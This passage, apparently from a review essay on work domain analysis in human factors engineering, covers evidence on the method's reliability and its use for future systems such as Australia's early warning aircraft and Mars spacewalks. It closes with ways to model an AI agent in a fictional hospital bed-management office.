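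The results outside process control are more mixed. In flexible manufacturing, where a factory switches between products, several researchers who tried the approach developed serious concerns about whether it suited the work, though a later project found some evidence that it helped. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, a retrospective published 25 years after the approach first appeared, acknowledges that many attempts to apply it, including some by the researchers who wrote the paper, led to usability concerns and misconceptions.

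*Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarizes an air traffic control experiment by Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) that is particularly relevant to people who will supervise AI. Participants monitored an automated system that detected conflicts between aircraft and recommended solutions, and they were to intervene when its advice looked wrong. Showing them the means-ends links led them to take control away from the automation whether or not it was faulty. Perhaps people who can see several good solutions have less reason to accept the recommended one. This is a problem if the automation is usually right and interventions are disruptive, but less of one if the designer wants to keep people capable of acting independently.

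### Do different analysts produce the same model?

If two analysts would draw very different hierarchies of the same hospital, any conclusion from one hierarchy may depend as much on the analyst as on the hospital. This matters a great deal when someone counts paths or deletes entries, because a single missing link can change the answer, but it matters less when the model is only a starting point for discussion.

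*Lessons from a comparison of work domain models* (Burns, Bisantz and Roth, 2004) compares two independently developed models of military command and control. When it was written, nobody had published an explicit comparison of models of similar systems. An earlier conference paper on the comparison, *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, says the systems were two similar naval combat vessels and the people comparing the models had also built the models.

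The models had similar content and similar types of entry, which Burns and colleagues took as evidence that WDA can capture fundamental purposes and constraints. Some of the differences were simply in how much each model covered and in how much detail. Others came from more basic choices:

- Sensors. The analysts disagreed about whether to include the ship's sensors explicitly. A model that includes them can show what the crew loses when one fails. A model that leaves them out describes the ship and its surroundings, but not how the crew comes to know about them.
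- Number of models. One approach used a single model for everything, while the other used several parts to represent the ship, the sea and the contacts, meaning the other craft that the ship detects.
- Abstract constraints. The analysts described the upper-level principles differently.

Burns and colleagues consider these choices legitimate, though they have different consequences for design. That seems reasonable, but it means a system doesn't have one correct hierarchy. An analyst should therefore explain these choices and, where a conclusion depends on them, try the alternative.

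The comparison is also too small to measure reliability. There was one model of each ship, so some of the differences may reflect the ships rather than the analysts. Some of the agreement may reflect similar training, since few people had learned the method at the time. In a proper test, several analysts would model the same system from the same material. Researchers would count the entries and links the models had in common, then ask the analysts to repeat the work some months later.

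Researchers have tested STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, three methods for identifying risks in complex systems. They checked whether analysts were consistent over time and how well their results matched a reference standard, and found only weak to moderate reliability and validity. These findings don't transfer directly to WDA, but they suggest that a method can have a clear procedure and still give inconsistent results.

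For a long time WDA had no clear procedure. In 2005, Naikar and colleagues observed that published studies gave very little information about how analysts had built their models, and that many analysts seemed to define the levels differently. They wrote out the nine steps partly so that other researchers could test the method, or at least parts of it. The steps should make models more consistent, as should lists of questions like Oh and Ham's, but researchers would still need to measure how closely different analysts' models agree.

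### Does a good model lead to a good design?

Even a reliable model may not show a designer what to build. Critics complain that CWA, the larger framework, does not directly inform design. For instance, a hierarchy can show that operators need to know about a plant's energy balance, but someone still has to invent a graphic that makes that balance easy to see.

In a 2012 review of design applications of CWA, most applications concerned interfaces. Designers applied the framework directly, with little help from other design methods, more often for mainly causal systems than for mainly intentional ones. This is probably because a conservation law specifies which quantities should balance, and a display can show them. A value such as "maximise privacy" gives a designer much less guidance on what to display.

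One response has been to add a design stage. A toolkit based on CWA gives analysts templates for recording what they noticed about a system and how they noticed it, so they can trace each design idea back to the analysis. This makes the reasoning easier to follow, but designers still have to come up with the ideas.

Naikar and colleagues list several uses of the method beyond interface design in the Australian military, including defining training needs for fighter aircraft, comparing competing design proposals, designing a team, and helping aircrews detect and recover from errors. They report extremely high demand for more such work. This shows that a large organisation found the method practical and wanted to keep using it, but nobody ran the same projects with another method, so we can't tell whether the decisions would have been worse without it.

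Burns describes using WDA in a strongly intentional setting, an online community working towards the United Nations' development goals. The analysts combined WDA with ideas about how communities form and sustain themselves, then used the result to redesign the community's website. A six-month study found significant improvements in the community's structure and presence. Burns calls this early encouragement, which seems right because the study covered only one community, and it may have changed for other reasons.

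Some practitioners have noticed that the people who build a model learn from doing so, but that there is little evidence that anyone else gains much from the finished product. New teams often start again from nothing. If these practitioners are right, part of the value lies in the discussion, and an organisation that buys a finished diagram from a consultant may miss it.

Almost all of this evidence comes from systems that researchers could observe. The technicians were repairing real instruments, and the Halden simulator reproduced a reactor that was already operating. DURESS exists only as a simulation, but it is complete, so an experimenter can list its components and check any diagnosis against the fault that was introduced. An analyst of an envisioned system has no experienced operators to record, no incident reports to check the model against and no known answer to compare with its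 predictions. The best experimental results also come from physical processes, where a pump's capabilities are known and conservation laws limit what can happen. These results give much less reason to trust a model of a future organisation in which AI agents choose their own methods.

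## How can a system that does not exist yet be modelled?

An analyst modelling a system that does not exist yet has no workers to observe. Around 2000, the human factors researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker called this the envisioned world problem. Studying today's workers helps only up to a point, because new technology changes the work. It can require different skills and create new ways for things to go wrong.

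Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, list the four challenges that Woods and Dekker described:

- Plurality. People have several versions of how the change will affect the work, and these may not agree.
- Underspecification. Each version is vague about much of what doing the job would involve.
- Lack of grounding. A concept can lose touch with the evidence about how such changes affect people, or even contradict it.
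- Overconfidence. Advocates expect the effects they have predicted, and no others.

For example, electronic medical records put a patient's history on a screen, but staff spent longer entering data, doctors found it harder to talk with patients face to face, and the quality of the notes sometimes fell. Miller and Feigh also cite an automated air traffic control system that took 14 years and $5 billion and never went into service. They blame this on a narrow focus on technology and a poor definition of the future work. A project of that size can fail for many reasons, but this one shows that people can spend years building a system without settling what it is for.

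### Starting from purposes

Most methods for designing a team need either a working system to watch or a list of tasks to divide up. Naikar points out that a first-of-a-kind system has neither. Nobody can write a full task list while the technical details are undecided, and workers will invent their own practices once they have used the system for a while.

WDA needs less information because it can start from a system's purpose. A government, for example, knows why it wants a surveillance aircraft before it knows which radar the aircraft will carry. An analyst can therefore start with the top three levels of the hierarchy and fill in the bottom two as designers propose equipment. If there are several proposals, the analyst can put each one under the same top three levels.

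Miller and Feigh argue more strongly that the top three levels stay the same whatever technology the work uses, and that most constraints on existing work will still hold in the future.

The first of these claims is hard to accept as it stands. Miller and Feigh also say that any new technology inevitably changes the work it enters, giving a change in work goals as an example. They may mean short-term goals, which don't belong on the top level anyway. But other analysts expect the purposes themselves to change. Neal, Flach and colleagues (2011), in *Envisaging the Future Air Traffic Management System*, used an abstraction hierarchy to study changes that the International Civil Aviation Organization had proposed for the following 15 years. They analysed changes in the system's purpose and priorities as well as in its functions and displays.

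An analysis of a future system can sensibly start with purposes, values and functions, because these usually change more slowly than equipment and tasks. That is enough to justify the method, but an analyst should still ask whether the new technology might change each of them.

Miller and Feigh recommend studying the present system, imagining it in the future setting with its existing tools, and looking for what stops working before proposing any new technology. Their example is a spacewalk on Mars. Today, specialists on Earth watch each spacewalk and help when something goes wrong. Up to July 2016, 28% of spacewalks had a significant incident that needed their immediate intervention. A radio message takes between 4 and 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so those specialists could not intervene in time. Someone or something closer to the astronaut would have to do that part of their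 job. An analyst can conclude this without guessing about future technology, because spacewalks cannot do without this function and the speed of light sets the delay.

### Choosing Australia's early warning aircraft

The best-known application of work domain analysis to a future system concerns an airborne early warning and control aircraft, a flying radar station whose crew track other aircraft and direct friendly fighters. Australia wanted to buy some but had little experience of them. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Airborne Early Warning and Control*, written before any had arrived, mentions American aircraft that had joined exercises in Australia and a few Australian officers who had served as crew on American and British ones. The version Australia wanted did not exist anywhere, and according to Naikar, there was no prototype, mock-up or simulator when her group did its work.

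Naikar and Sanderson (2001) used WDA to help evaluate the competing designs. A buyer who checks every piece of equipment against a technical specification may still not know whether the pieces will do the job together. A hierarchy lets an evaluator follow the links from each company's radar or consoles up to the aircraft's purposes, and compare what each proposal would make easier or harder.

Naikar later reviewed four projects for the Australian defence department, including this one, and reports that each analysis produced something that existing solutions or other techniques had not. None of the four included an empirical test of the result. Such a test would have been very difficult here because Australia bought only one of the designs, and nobody can find out how well the others would have served it.

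### Designing its crew

Naikar, Pearce, Drumm and Sanderson (2003) then used CWA to design the crew. The aircraft's missions would vary, so they looked for a crew structure whose size, number of command levels and division of work could change.

One version has seven positions. A mission commander leads, and most of the others combine two jobs, such as directing fighters and general surveillance. A deputy mission commander takes over administrative work when the commander is too busy. At other times, the deputy can do other work or act as a spare so the rest of the crew can take longer breaks. A conventional task list might have given the deputy a full-time job that was only sometimes necessary.

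The team had no aircraft in which to test the crew design. Miller and Feigh cite the study as an example of work that did not get far beyond a concept on paper. Experts in the field provided the main check, judging the design suitable and better than the others they had considered.

Even so, the air force adopted the crew design, and the defence department changed the aircraft's technical specification to support it. The department made these changes before it signed a contract with the manufacturer, so they cost the government nothing. This is a strong argument for analysing a system early, because correcting the same problem after delivery could have meant rebuilding part of the aircraft.

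Naikar acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence that the crew design was effective, or that it was better than a design produced by another method. She instead judges the project by its usefulness, which she assesses in terms of impact (whether the analysis influenced what people did) and uniqueness (whether it contributed something that the usual techniques could not).

The project does well on impact, but a wrong analysis can also have impact if the customer believes it. The department seems to have understood this, since it took separate steps to manage the risk that the crew design would prove unsuitable.

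Naikar's argument that standard techniques cannot readily be used for a first-of-a-kind system is more open to dispute. *Analysis of Cognitive Work for Large-Scale Socio-Technical Systems* (Lintern, 2009) uses a task-based analysis of a very similar job, that of a weapons director on an American early warning aircraft. In that analysis, the director has difficulty following the main threats on a cluttered screen and estimating where a fighter will meet its target when the two are far apart on the display. Australian planners could have expected their own crews to have the same difficulties. Lintern sees no difference in principle between the two approaches on this point. Task analysts have mostly improved existing systems, but they sometimes apply the lessons to future ones, and Vicente accepts that a study of current practice can inform a work analysis of a future system.

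### Cases with more to observe

Other future systems are new versions of something familiar. Bisantz, Roth and colleagues (2003) took part in the early design of a US naval ship. According to Naikar's review, this work produced recommendations on what to automate and how to allocate roles. A navy has to decide these things early because the size of the crew affects much of the rest of the ship. This was also work on a real project rather than a controlled study, and Naikar notes that applications of this kind lack empirical evaluation.

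Bisantz and Roth later helped to compare two separately built models of naval vessels, which differed in whether they included the ship's sensors. This difference matters more for a ship that has not been built, because the crew of an existing ship would soon point out that the sensors were missing. A model without sensors gives little help to designers who are deciding how much of the sensor work to automate.

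Miller and Feigh's spacewalk project gives the fullest account of how an analyst can get from a model to a product. The project took four years, about two of which were spent on modelling. They interviewed flight controllers and managers at NASA and studied recordings of spacewalks going back to the Apollo missions. They drew one hierarchy for the people involved in a spacewalk and another for the environment around them.

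The models helped the researchers decide what to work on. Two functions stood out because controllers had to think about them whenever they dealt with anything else: keeping the spacewalk to its timeline and managing the astronauts' life support. The analysis also identified the person most likely to need help on Mars as the crew member who stays inside while the others go out, and who would take over some of the controllers' work.

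The hierarchies alone did not give Miller and Feigh a complete design. They found the hierarchies hard to explain to experts and got more from decision ladders, diagrams from the second phase of CWA that show what a person needs to know to reach a decision. They turned each of these needs into a software requirement. Next they joined NASA's simulated missions on Earth to see what the future work might be like. Finally, they built a smaller simulation in a laboratory, where they tested two workstations with people new to the job, one with paper tools like today's and the other with new software. They report that the software was later put into use.

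Systems designers normally combine methods in this way. The National Academies' *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) groups WDA with scenarios, prototypes and simulations as methods that contribute mainly during design. A prototype can reveal problems that a diagram cannot, because someone has to use it.

### Redesigning a football department

McLean, Rath and colleagues (2021), in *With Crisis Comes Opportunity*, applied WDA to an organisation that had to change quickly. The COVID-19 pandemic had stopped professional sport, and Australian Football League clubs were losing income. The researchers modelled one club's football department, which coaches, trains, treats and recruits players, to find changes that might help it when competition resumed.

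The data came from three online workshops with five experts from the club, who had worked in the sport for 16 years on average. In the first workshop, the experts answered questions about each level while a researcher drew a draft hierarchy on a shared screen. Two researchers then added the links, and the experts corrected the result in the second workshop. The finished model had 2 purposes, 25 values, 40 functions, 28 processes and 38 kinds of object. The experts also listed everyone who worked in the department and matched them to the entries in the model.

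Several of the findings are the kind that people inside an organisation may overlook:

- One of the two purposes was to win premierships, which the club had gone for long periods without doing. McLean and colleagues suggested adding smaller goals that it could reach, so that staff and players would still have something to aim for in a poor season.
- The club valued its culture and the empowerment of its players, but it was doubtful whether it had any valid way to measure either.
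- The group of senior players who were supposed to be leaders took part in only 4 of the 40 functions.
- Several software packages all served the single process of capturing data from games and training, so the club might have been able to save money by dropping some.

McLean and colleagues also suggested replacing some specialist staff with a smaller number of generalists. The model shows which roles share a function, but it does not establish that this would work, because it does not show whether one person has the time or skill to do the work of three. The researchers accept that someone would have to examine the particular roles before cutting any.

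They also warn that, because their links have no weights, culture may look less important or less well supported than it is. Yet they suggested that the club might move resources towards culture, partly because fewer functions seemed to support it. The experts knew that a restructuring was coming and may have had their own interests in mind. No current players took part, although the criticisms drawn from the model were largely about how the club treated them.

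In this case WDA described a department that already existed, and only the suggestions concerned the future. The paper does not cover the club's own redesign, so it does not report whether the club followed any of the suggestions or whether they helped.

### Cummings's objection

Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, is among the critics who doubt that the method suits every future system. One doubt is about revolutionary systems, which have no predecessor. Their analysts have no operators or accident reports from older systems to consult, as the analyst of a new power station does. The critics also doubt that the method suits command and control, where people direct forces or other resources towards an aim, because what happens there depends more on intentions than on physics.

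These two problems make each other worse. In a power station, conservation laws help the analyst notice omissions, but there is no equivalent check for a list of a commander's priorities. The analyst has to ask people whether the list is complete, and nobody has the experience to answer that for a revolutionary system. War also involves an enemy, who has opposing purposes and good reasons to hide them.

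One answer is that few systems are revolutionary at every level. The Australian aircraft was new equipment, but other air forces had flown early warning aircraft for decades, and people on the ground already directed fighters by radar. An analyst could learn about purposes and functions from both, even though the bottom two levels were blank. Miller and Feigh similarly treat spacewalks on Mars as a future version of existing work. This answer works well for such systems but is less useful when the purposes or functions are themselves new. For example, researchers have since used WDA to model a combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence, which has no close predecessor to learn from.

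Cummings's own research also supplied part of a remedy. Like her, Miller and Feigh started with an information flow model, which maps who is involved in the work and what they tell one another. The model helped them find more experts to consult and see how much of a spacewalk was run from the ground, which even some well-informed people at NASA had not realised.

Another answer is to include intentions in the hierarchy alongside physical limits. Aminoff, Meijer and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Implementation Context of a Telemedicine Service*, did this for a remote advice service for bile duct procedures before it expanded to four more hospitals. They could not fit everything into one hierarchy, so they drew one for treatment, where equipment and the patient's condition set most of the limits; one for administration, where budgets and policies mattered more; and one for training and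 research. Separating them made it easier to see where the hospitals differed, and where pressure to be efficient might displace a service whose benefits would take time to appear.

Lintern applied the idea to warfare. He describes a prototype display for analysts studying an insurgency, which shows the values and priorities of both the insurgents and the allied forces. The model can therefore include intentions, but this doesn't make them easier to discover. The hospital staff could explain their priorities in an interview, but insurgents are unlikely to, so the analysts would have to estimate theirs.

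Defenders can also point to the amount of work on command and control. Jenkins (2008) wrote a doctoral thesis on applying CWA to it. *Using work domain analysis to evaluate the impact of technological change* used a hierarchy to relate changes in equipment at a UK army headquarters to overall performance. Naikar's review lists a controlled experiment in which an ecological display for military command and control outperformed an existing one. However, she adds that each type of system outside process control had only one or two such experiments.

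Lintern analysed the part of an air operations centre that chooses targets. Three people worked on each target in turn, each doing part of the job. He recommended combining their work into a single role, and adding people to that role when there were more targets. This would reduce handovers, but the recommendation depended on his assumption that the three had similar skills and authority.

These examples counter the claim that WDA cannot cope with command and control at all. But the army headquarters and the targeting cell were already operating, so an analyst could watch people and ask them questions. The two cases therefore do not show how well WDA works for a system that is both intentional and new. The Australian aircraft and the American ship are closer to that combination, but nobody measured how good the resulting designs were.

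### Has anyone checked a prediction?

There appears to be no published study that compares a WDA model made before a system existed with the same system in use. This is a serious gap, given that researchers have been building such models for more than twenty years.

The Australian aircraft would be a good candidate because there has been a real crew to study for years. The air force had expected to be operating seven aircraft by 2005 but bought six, and Shephard's *Australia accepts final Wedgetail AEW&C design* (2012) dates the completion of the purchase to December 2012. The Royal Australian Air Force's *A30* (2023), an official history of the aircraft, shows one at an exercise in Nevada in 2016 and another flying with fighters on a deployment to Guam in 2020.

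Naikar foresaw that if the crew in such a study performed well, the cause might be their displays rather than the way their jobs are organised, and any other crew design might have done just as well. Good performance would therefore not show that WDA had produced the best crew design. Researchers could still answer simpler questions, such as whether crews change their roles between missions as the design intended and whether the deputy commander's position is useful. They could also look for functions that crews now perform but the original hierarchy omits.

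There is reason to expect omissions in the early model, because the aircraft's role grew. According to Defense.info's *RAAF Chief Air Marshal Chipman Talks About the Wedgetail Approach*, the air force first thought of the aircraft as a way to move an existing ground-based command role into the air. It became much more than that, and now collects information from many sources, adds its own and sends the result to the fighters. The early model may have accommodated this change easily if it already had a general function such as sharing information. Otherwise, the change reached the third level of the hierarchy, one of the three that are supposed to stay the same whatever the technology. Anyone with access to the original model could check whether it had such a function.

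Neal and colleagues' 15-year horizon has passed, so their expectations for air traffic management can now be compared with what happened. Aminoff and colleagues identified differences between hospitals that might interfere with the telemedicine service, but thought that staff might be motivated enough to overcome the early disruption. A follow-up could compare these expectations with how the service fared at each hospital. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had said beforehand which hospitals they expected to struggle, because a claim that something "might" happen is hard to prove wrong.

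The spacewalk project came closest to a test, because people used the software in a simulation. But Miller and Feigh built that simulation themselves, partly from requirements drawn from their own models. If they had overlooked something important about work on Mars, the simulation would probably have lacked it too. They acknowledge that they had to make many assumptions and that they did not take the laboratory results back to the larger simulated missions.

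Checks of this kind are easier when the system already exists. Lintern describes a task-based study of an emergency response team at a nuclear power plant, in which Klinger and Klein (1999) recommended clearer roles, a new room layout and fewer staff. The plant made the changes, and later exercises were quieter and less confused, with a lower workload even though there were fewer people. This is not conclusive because there was no comparison group, but the researchers did see what happened after the plant followed their recommendations. None of the published accounts of WDA for future systems described here includes such a follow-up.

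## Where does an AI agent belong in the hierarchy?

Australia's planners could put an aircraft's radar on the bottom level of a hierarchy because it was plainly equipment, and they could design the crew separately. An AI agent is harder to place because a hospital can buy it and switch it off like a scanner, but it also decides what to do and operates other equipment, as the staff do.

Classical WDA describes only the surroundings in which people act and leaves out the people themselves. But when an AI agent messages a hospital ward, the agent is part of the surroundings of the nurse who reads the message, and the nurse's reply is part of the agent's surroundings. The analyst therefore has to decide first whose work the model describes.

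### An older dispute about people and machines

Long before there were AI agents, analysts argued about whether people and automation belong in the hierarchy. Naikar and colleagues discuss this as a question about control systems, meaning the people and automatic devices that direct the rest of a system. Rasmussen never stated whether control systems belong in the hierarchy, but some of his models list categories of staff. Vicente wrote that WDA describes the thing under control independently of any particular worker, automation, event, task, goal or interface. Some analysts took this to mean that people and automation must be left out, yet Vicente also included staff in some of his own models.

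Naikar and colleagues conclude that Vicente probably wanted to exclude the behaviour of control systems rather than the systems themselves. On this reading, an analyst can record what a person or machine is able to do, but not the course of action it takes. They give two reasons for including control systems. First, most control systems are themselves under somebody's control, since managers direct staff and staff direct automation. Second, workers have to reason about control systems. Someone planning a shift, for example, needs to know who and what will be available, and what each can do.

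Both reasons apply to AI agents, but the line between capability and behaviour is harder to draw for an agent than for a pump. "The agent can book a transfer" describes a capability, and "the agent booked a transfer at 2 a.m." describes behaviour. "The agent tends to book transfers at night" falls between the two, and a supervisor would want to know it. Naikar and colleagues offer their short discussion as a starting point and say the question needs more research.

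### A fictional bed-management office

A fictional example can show what follows from each way of drawing an agent. A hospital's bed-management office finds a bed for each new patient and arranges moves between wards. Before it has an agent, its hierarchy might contain these entries:

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | A suitable bed for every patient, compliance with privacy law |
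| Values and priority measures | Minimise waiting, minimise moves between wards, minimise infection risk |
| Purpose-related functions | Tracking beds, matching patients to beds, coordinating with wards, transferring patients |
| Object-related processes | Storing patient data, carrying messages, recording bookings, accommodating patients |
| Physical objects | Records system, messaging system, booking system, beds |

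The office then adds an AI agent that can read records, message wards and book transfers. The hospital has instructed the agent to keep as few beds empty as possible.

One night in the first few months, the agent moves a sleeping patient to another ward at 2 a.m. so that someone in the emergency department can have the bed. This shortens one patient's wait, but the office also tries to avoid unnecessary moves. Later in that period, the supplier switches the agent off for a day to repair a fault. A useful model should help the hospital understand the transfer and prepare for the outage.

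### Listing the agent as equipment

An analyst can put the agent on the bottom level and its abilities on the level above. This adds one object and three processes:

- Reading records, which serves tracking beds and matching patients to beds.
- Sending messages, which serves coordinating with wards.
- Booking transfers, which serves transferring patients.

To prepare for the outage, the analyst deletes the agent from the model and looks for functions left without any means. The result is misleading if the model contains the agent but no staff. The records system still stores patient data, but nothing in the model can read it, so the office appears to stop working. Bed managers did this job before the agent arrived and could do it again, so the analyst should list them too and link them to the same three processes. Each function then keeps at least one means when the agent is gone.

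The corrected drawing still doesn't show whether two bed managers can make 60 bookings in a day, or whether they remember how after a year of relying on the agent. It also doesn't show that both the agent and the managers need the booking system to book a transfer.

Lintern and Zhang (2024), in *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, put people and automation on the same level, among the physical resources. Each has sensors, actuators and a means of processing information. They modelled a car with no automation, a car that controls its own speed and steering while the driver supervises, and a highly automated car that does all the driving in specified conditions. In the manual car, every technical function depends on the driver. In the highly automated car, the driver only chooses the destination and any stops, so Lintern and Zhang removed nearly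 all the driver's other links and faded out the pedals and steering wheel.

Redrawing the links also showed that owners' manuals and sales briefings matter more with partial automation than they did in a manual car. Drivers can usually learn a new feature by trying it or watching someone else, but the limits of partial automation are not obvious from the controls. Briefings might also matter more in the bed-management office. Ward nurses would need to know what the agent can read and whether it understands a reply such as "not until the porter is back", so the staff briefing should probably be in the model too.

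Lintern and Zhang then compared their drawings with six accidents that the US National Transportation Safety Board had investigated. Four involved Teslas with partial automation. In each one, the car's sensors failed to detect a possible collision and the driver was not paying attention. The other two involved highly automated test vehicles. One struck a pedestrian, and the other stopped safely behind a truck, which then reversed slowly into it. Lintern and Zhang put question marks on the links between automated driving and safety to show that these links are doubtful.

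The reversing truck accident shows a weakness in describing automation as a list of processes. Lintern and Zhang regard it as more than a detection failure, because the automation also had to anticipate what the truck would do. A list that includes detecting, braking and steering does not show how well the car chooses between them. Six accidents also can't show how common such failures are. Manuals rarely explain what each part is ultimately for, so Lintern and Zhang inferred many of the links in the hierarchy from their own knowledge. Other analysts might have drawn them differently.

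The night transfer in the hospital causes a similar difficulty. The drawing shows that the agent can book a transfer and that the office wants to minimise moves. It does not show that the agent's instruction omits this value. The analyst could list the instruction as a physical object, but the instruction contains a priority, and the drawing includes only the office's priorities.

### Leaving the agent out

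An analyst who follows the strict reading of Vicente leaves the office's hierarchy unchanged. The agent is an actor, like the bed managers, and the hierarchy describes the resources that any actor in the office can use and the constraints they must respect.

This makes the model useful before the hospital has chosen an agent. The hospital could give it to several suppliers as a description of the job. The night transfer reduced waiting but required an extra move, and the hospital could also use the model to assess it no matter who made the booking.

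In *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, Amelink (2010) starts from this separation to develop a way of designing automation. He argues that a system could seem less complex to its operator if the operator and the automation worked from the same representation of the constraints. In the hospital, the bed managers and the agent would then share one list of values. An agent that considers only empty beds is working from a shorter list than the bed managers, and comparing its instruction with the hierarchy would reveal this before it moved any patients.

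But somebody has to supervise the agent, and a model that omits the agent gives the supervisor little help. Amelink's thesis opens with the Turkish Airlines crash on approach to Amsterdam in February 2009. The Dutch Safety Board found that the crew had no information about how a fault in the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, affected the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Only one indication on their displays referred to the autothrottle's incorrect mode. A model of the aircraft that left out the autothrottle could not represent this dependency.

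A drawing that never included the agent doesn't change during the outage either. This is partly correct, because patients need beds whether or not the agent is running. But the drawing doesn't show the hospital that several functions are about to lose the only thing performing them.

A compromise is to leave the entries unchanged and shade those for which the agent is responsible. In financial trading, for example, the same hierarchy can describe two different systems. In one, a trader decides what to hold and in what proportions, and software prepares the orders, so all the purposes and values belong to the trader. In the other, an algorithm buys and sells whenever prices meet set conditions. Making a profit is then shaded as the algorithm's purpose, while obeying the law remains the trader's.

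Shading the hospital's hierarchy might show that the agent is responsible for minimising waiting and the bed managers for minimising moves. This would partly explain the night transfer, since nobody responsible for avoiding moves took part in the decision. During the outage, somebody has to take over the shaded entries. The shading is also a first step towards dividing work between people and agents, though it doesn't establish that the division is good.

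### Giving the agent its own hierarchy

Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, observed that published analyses had not explored how to represent automated components, even though operators were known to have trouble with such components. In their camera example, one hierarchy describes the parts that someone has to control, and another describes the automation that can control them, for instance by setting the exposure. Links between the hierarchies show how the automation and the rest of the camera affect each other.

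A separate hierarchy for the hospital's agent might look like this:

| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Keep the hospital's beds in use |
| Values and priority measures | Minimise the hours that beds stand empty |
| Purpose-related functions | Finding empty beds, choosing patients, getting agreement from wards, arranging transfers |
| Object-related processes | Searching records, writing text, sending and receiving messages, entering bookings |
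| Physical objects | Language model, stored instructions, access permissions, connections to hospital systems, activity log |

The analyst then links the two hierarchies. The agent's "finding empty beds" serves the office's "tracking beds", and its "arranging transfers" serves "transferring patients". The agent depends on the office's records, messaging and booking systems, so the analyst adds links near the bottom as well.

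The night transfer happened because the agent has only one value, and its hierarchy has no counterpart to "minimise moves between wards" or "minimise infection risk". The top two levels are a good place to look for such mismatches. In the nuclear control room project that Naikar and colleagues cite, the groups had very different goals but shared many physical components. An agent and an office could likewise use the same beds and computers but have different goals.

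The top level records the purpose that the hospital or supplier gave the agent, which a reader could easily mistake for what the agent will pursue. The two are likely to be close in a camera, because engineers specify how the automation sets the exposure, but an AI agent may interpret a written instruction in a way its author did not expect. The analyst should therefore treat the agent's values as a hypothesis and check them against the activity log. For example, if the agent regularly leaves isolation rooms empty, it may be accounting for infection risk without having been told to.

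Separate hierarchies also let the hospital plan for partial outages. Suppose it withdraws the agent's permission to enter bookings but leaves everything else running. The agent can still find beds, choose patients and ask wards whether they agree, but a person must enter the bookings. A model that lists the agent as a single object can't show this unless the analyst also records which permission each process needs.

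Mazaeva and Bisantz compared their hierarchies with decision ladders, the diagrams Miller and Feigh used in their spacewalk project, and found that the two gave different information. The hierarchy shows which components the automation uses for control and how these support its purposes. The decision ladder shows how automated steps alternate with the user's. In the hospital, a ladder would show that the agent waits for a ward's reply before it books a transfer, and the hierarchy would show that the reply depends on the messaging connection. Mazaeva and Bisantz argue that operators need both kinds of information.

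The main disadvantage of a separate hierarchy when planning ahead is that the analyst must know a lot about the agent. Burns, Bisantz and Roth suggested separate hierarchies for automation after comparing two naval models. They thought analysts might draw the automation's hierarchy later, once designers had decided how much to automate. A hospital that is still deciding whether to buy an agent could fill in the top two levels of the agent's hierarchy as requirements, but would have to guess at most of the rest.

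### Nesting hierarchies by level of control

Amelink also began with one hierarchy, for an automatic flight control system that manages an aircraft's energy. It contained so many constraints that they obscured the energy principles he wanted to show. Grouping functions made these principles clearer but left out other parts of the design. He therefore separated the control problems and drew a hierarchy for each. He called the result an abstraction-sophistication analysis.

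He applied it while designing SmartUAV, a system for controlling several small drones from a laptop. It has six levels of control: flight, flight control, aviate, navigate, mission and joint mission. These range from the physics of the drone in the air to what several drones achieve together. Each level has its own abstraction hierarchy and can use what the automation achieves on the level below. For example, once a drone can hold its course automatically, someone planning its route no longer has to think about the control surfaces.

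The bed-management office might have three levels of control:

- Hospital plan. The purpose is to have enough beds of the right kind over the next day. The means include transfers that staff can rely on to happen on time.
- Single transfer. The purpose is to get one patient safely into one bed. The means include a porter, a clean bed and an accurate booking.
- Record handling. The purpose is to keep the hospital's computer entries correct. The means are the records and booking systems.

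In this model, the agent's goal comes from the level above the one it works on. If a bed manager writes the hospital plan and the agent carries out single transfers, the manager sets the goal, such as moving a particular patient by noon. If the agent also writes the plan, it sets its own goals for each transfer, and the hospital controls only the plan's purposes and values. This changes the bed manager's job considerably, but a drawing that listed only the agent's processes would not show the change, because the agent still reads records, sends messages and books transfers.

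The nested model also traces the fault in the night transfer to the plan, which treated a sleeping patient's bed as available. The booking was accurate and the patient arrived safely, so nothing went wrong with record handling or the transfer itself. Training the agent to write better messages or make fewer booking errors would not have prevented the mistake.

The outage affects the levels of the hierarchy differently. Staff can enter bookings by hand, but transfers may take longer. If they do, a plan that relies on 20 quick transfers before noon will fail, even though the hospital still has every bed and every function.

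Amelink's last case study was sailboat racing, which he chose because it has little automation. A crew has to handle the boat well before it can sail fast, and it needs speed to carry out its tactics. He concluded that human performance is part of the work domain, contrary to the original formulations of WDA, and that a single hierarchy could not represent it. This goes further than Naikar and colleagues, who would include what people can do but exclude their behaviour. Amelink's view makes sense for the hospital plan because a planner relies on transfers happening on time, which depends on how well the porters, nurses and agent perform.

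SmartUAV's designers used the levels of control from the start, so the levels match how they built the automation. A single language model, by contrast, might read a record, choose a patient and rewrite the plan with no boundary between the steps. The three hospital levels therefore describe the hospital's work, not the agent's internal structure. That description can still be useful, since Amelink found nested control problems in sailing, where there was almost no automation to impose them. He acknowledges that the method did not in itself make SmartUAV less complex to design, although it helped him understand where the complexity came from.

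### Modelling intent

Some researchers have used WDA to describe what a person intends, so that a machine can work out what that person is likely to do. They were thinking of uncrewed aircraft that may fly as wingmen to fighter pilots by about 2040. The radio link between the two could fail, and the wingman would then have to act as the pilot expected without being told. Instead of the usual five levels, they used six:

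1. Frames: how the person understands the situation, for example as a reconnaissance mission or a lost link.
2. Effects: the goals, which were to achieve the mission, uphold safety and uphold security.
3. Values: measures of performance, and constraints such as the rules of engagement.
4. Generic: plans, procedures and what to do if something goes wrong.
5. Implementations: activities such as navigating and communicating.
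6. Physical: the aircraft, data links, weather and other objects.

The researchers drew on eight earlier documents and interviewed seven Swedish experts: four fighter pilots, an operator of uncrewed aircraft and two specialists. The experts talked through a reconnaissance mission in which the link to the wingman suddenly failed. Four would continue as long as the wingman seemed to be following its search plan. Two would abort the mission and have the wingman land or crash in a designated area, to protect people on the ground. One, a fighter pilot, saw destroying the wingman as an option because it carried valuable information.

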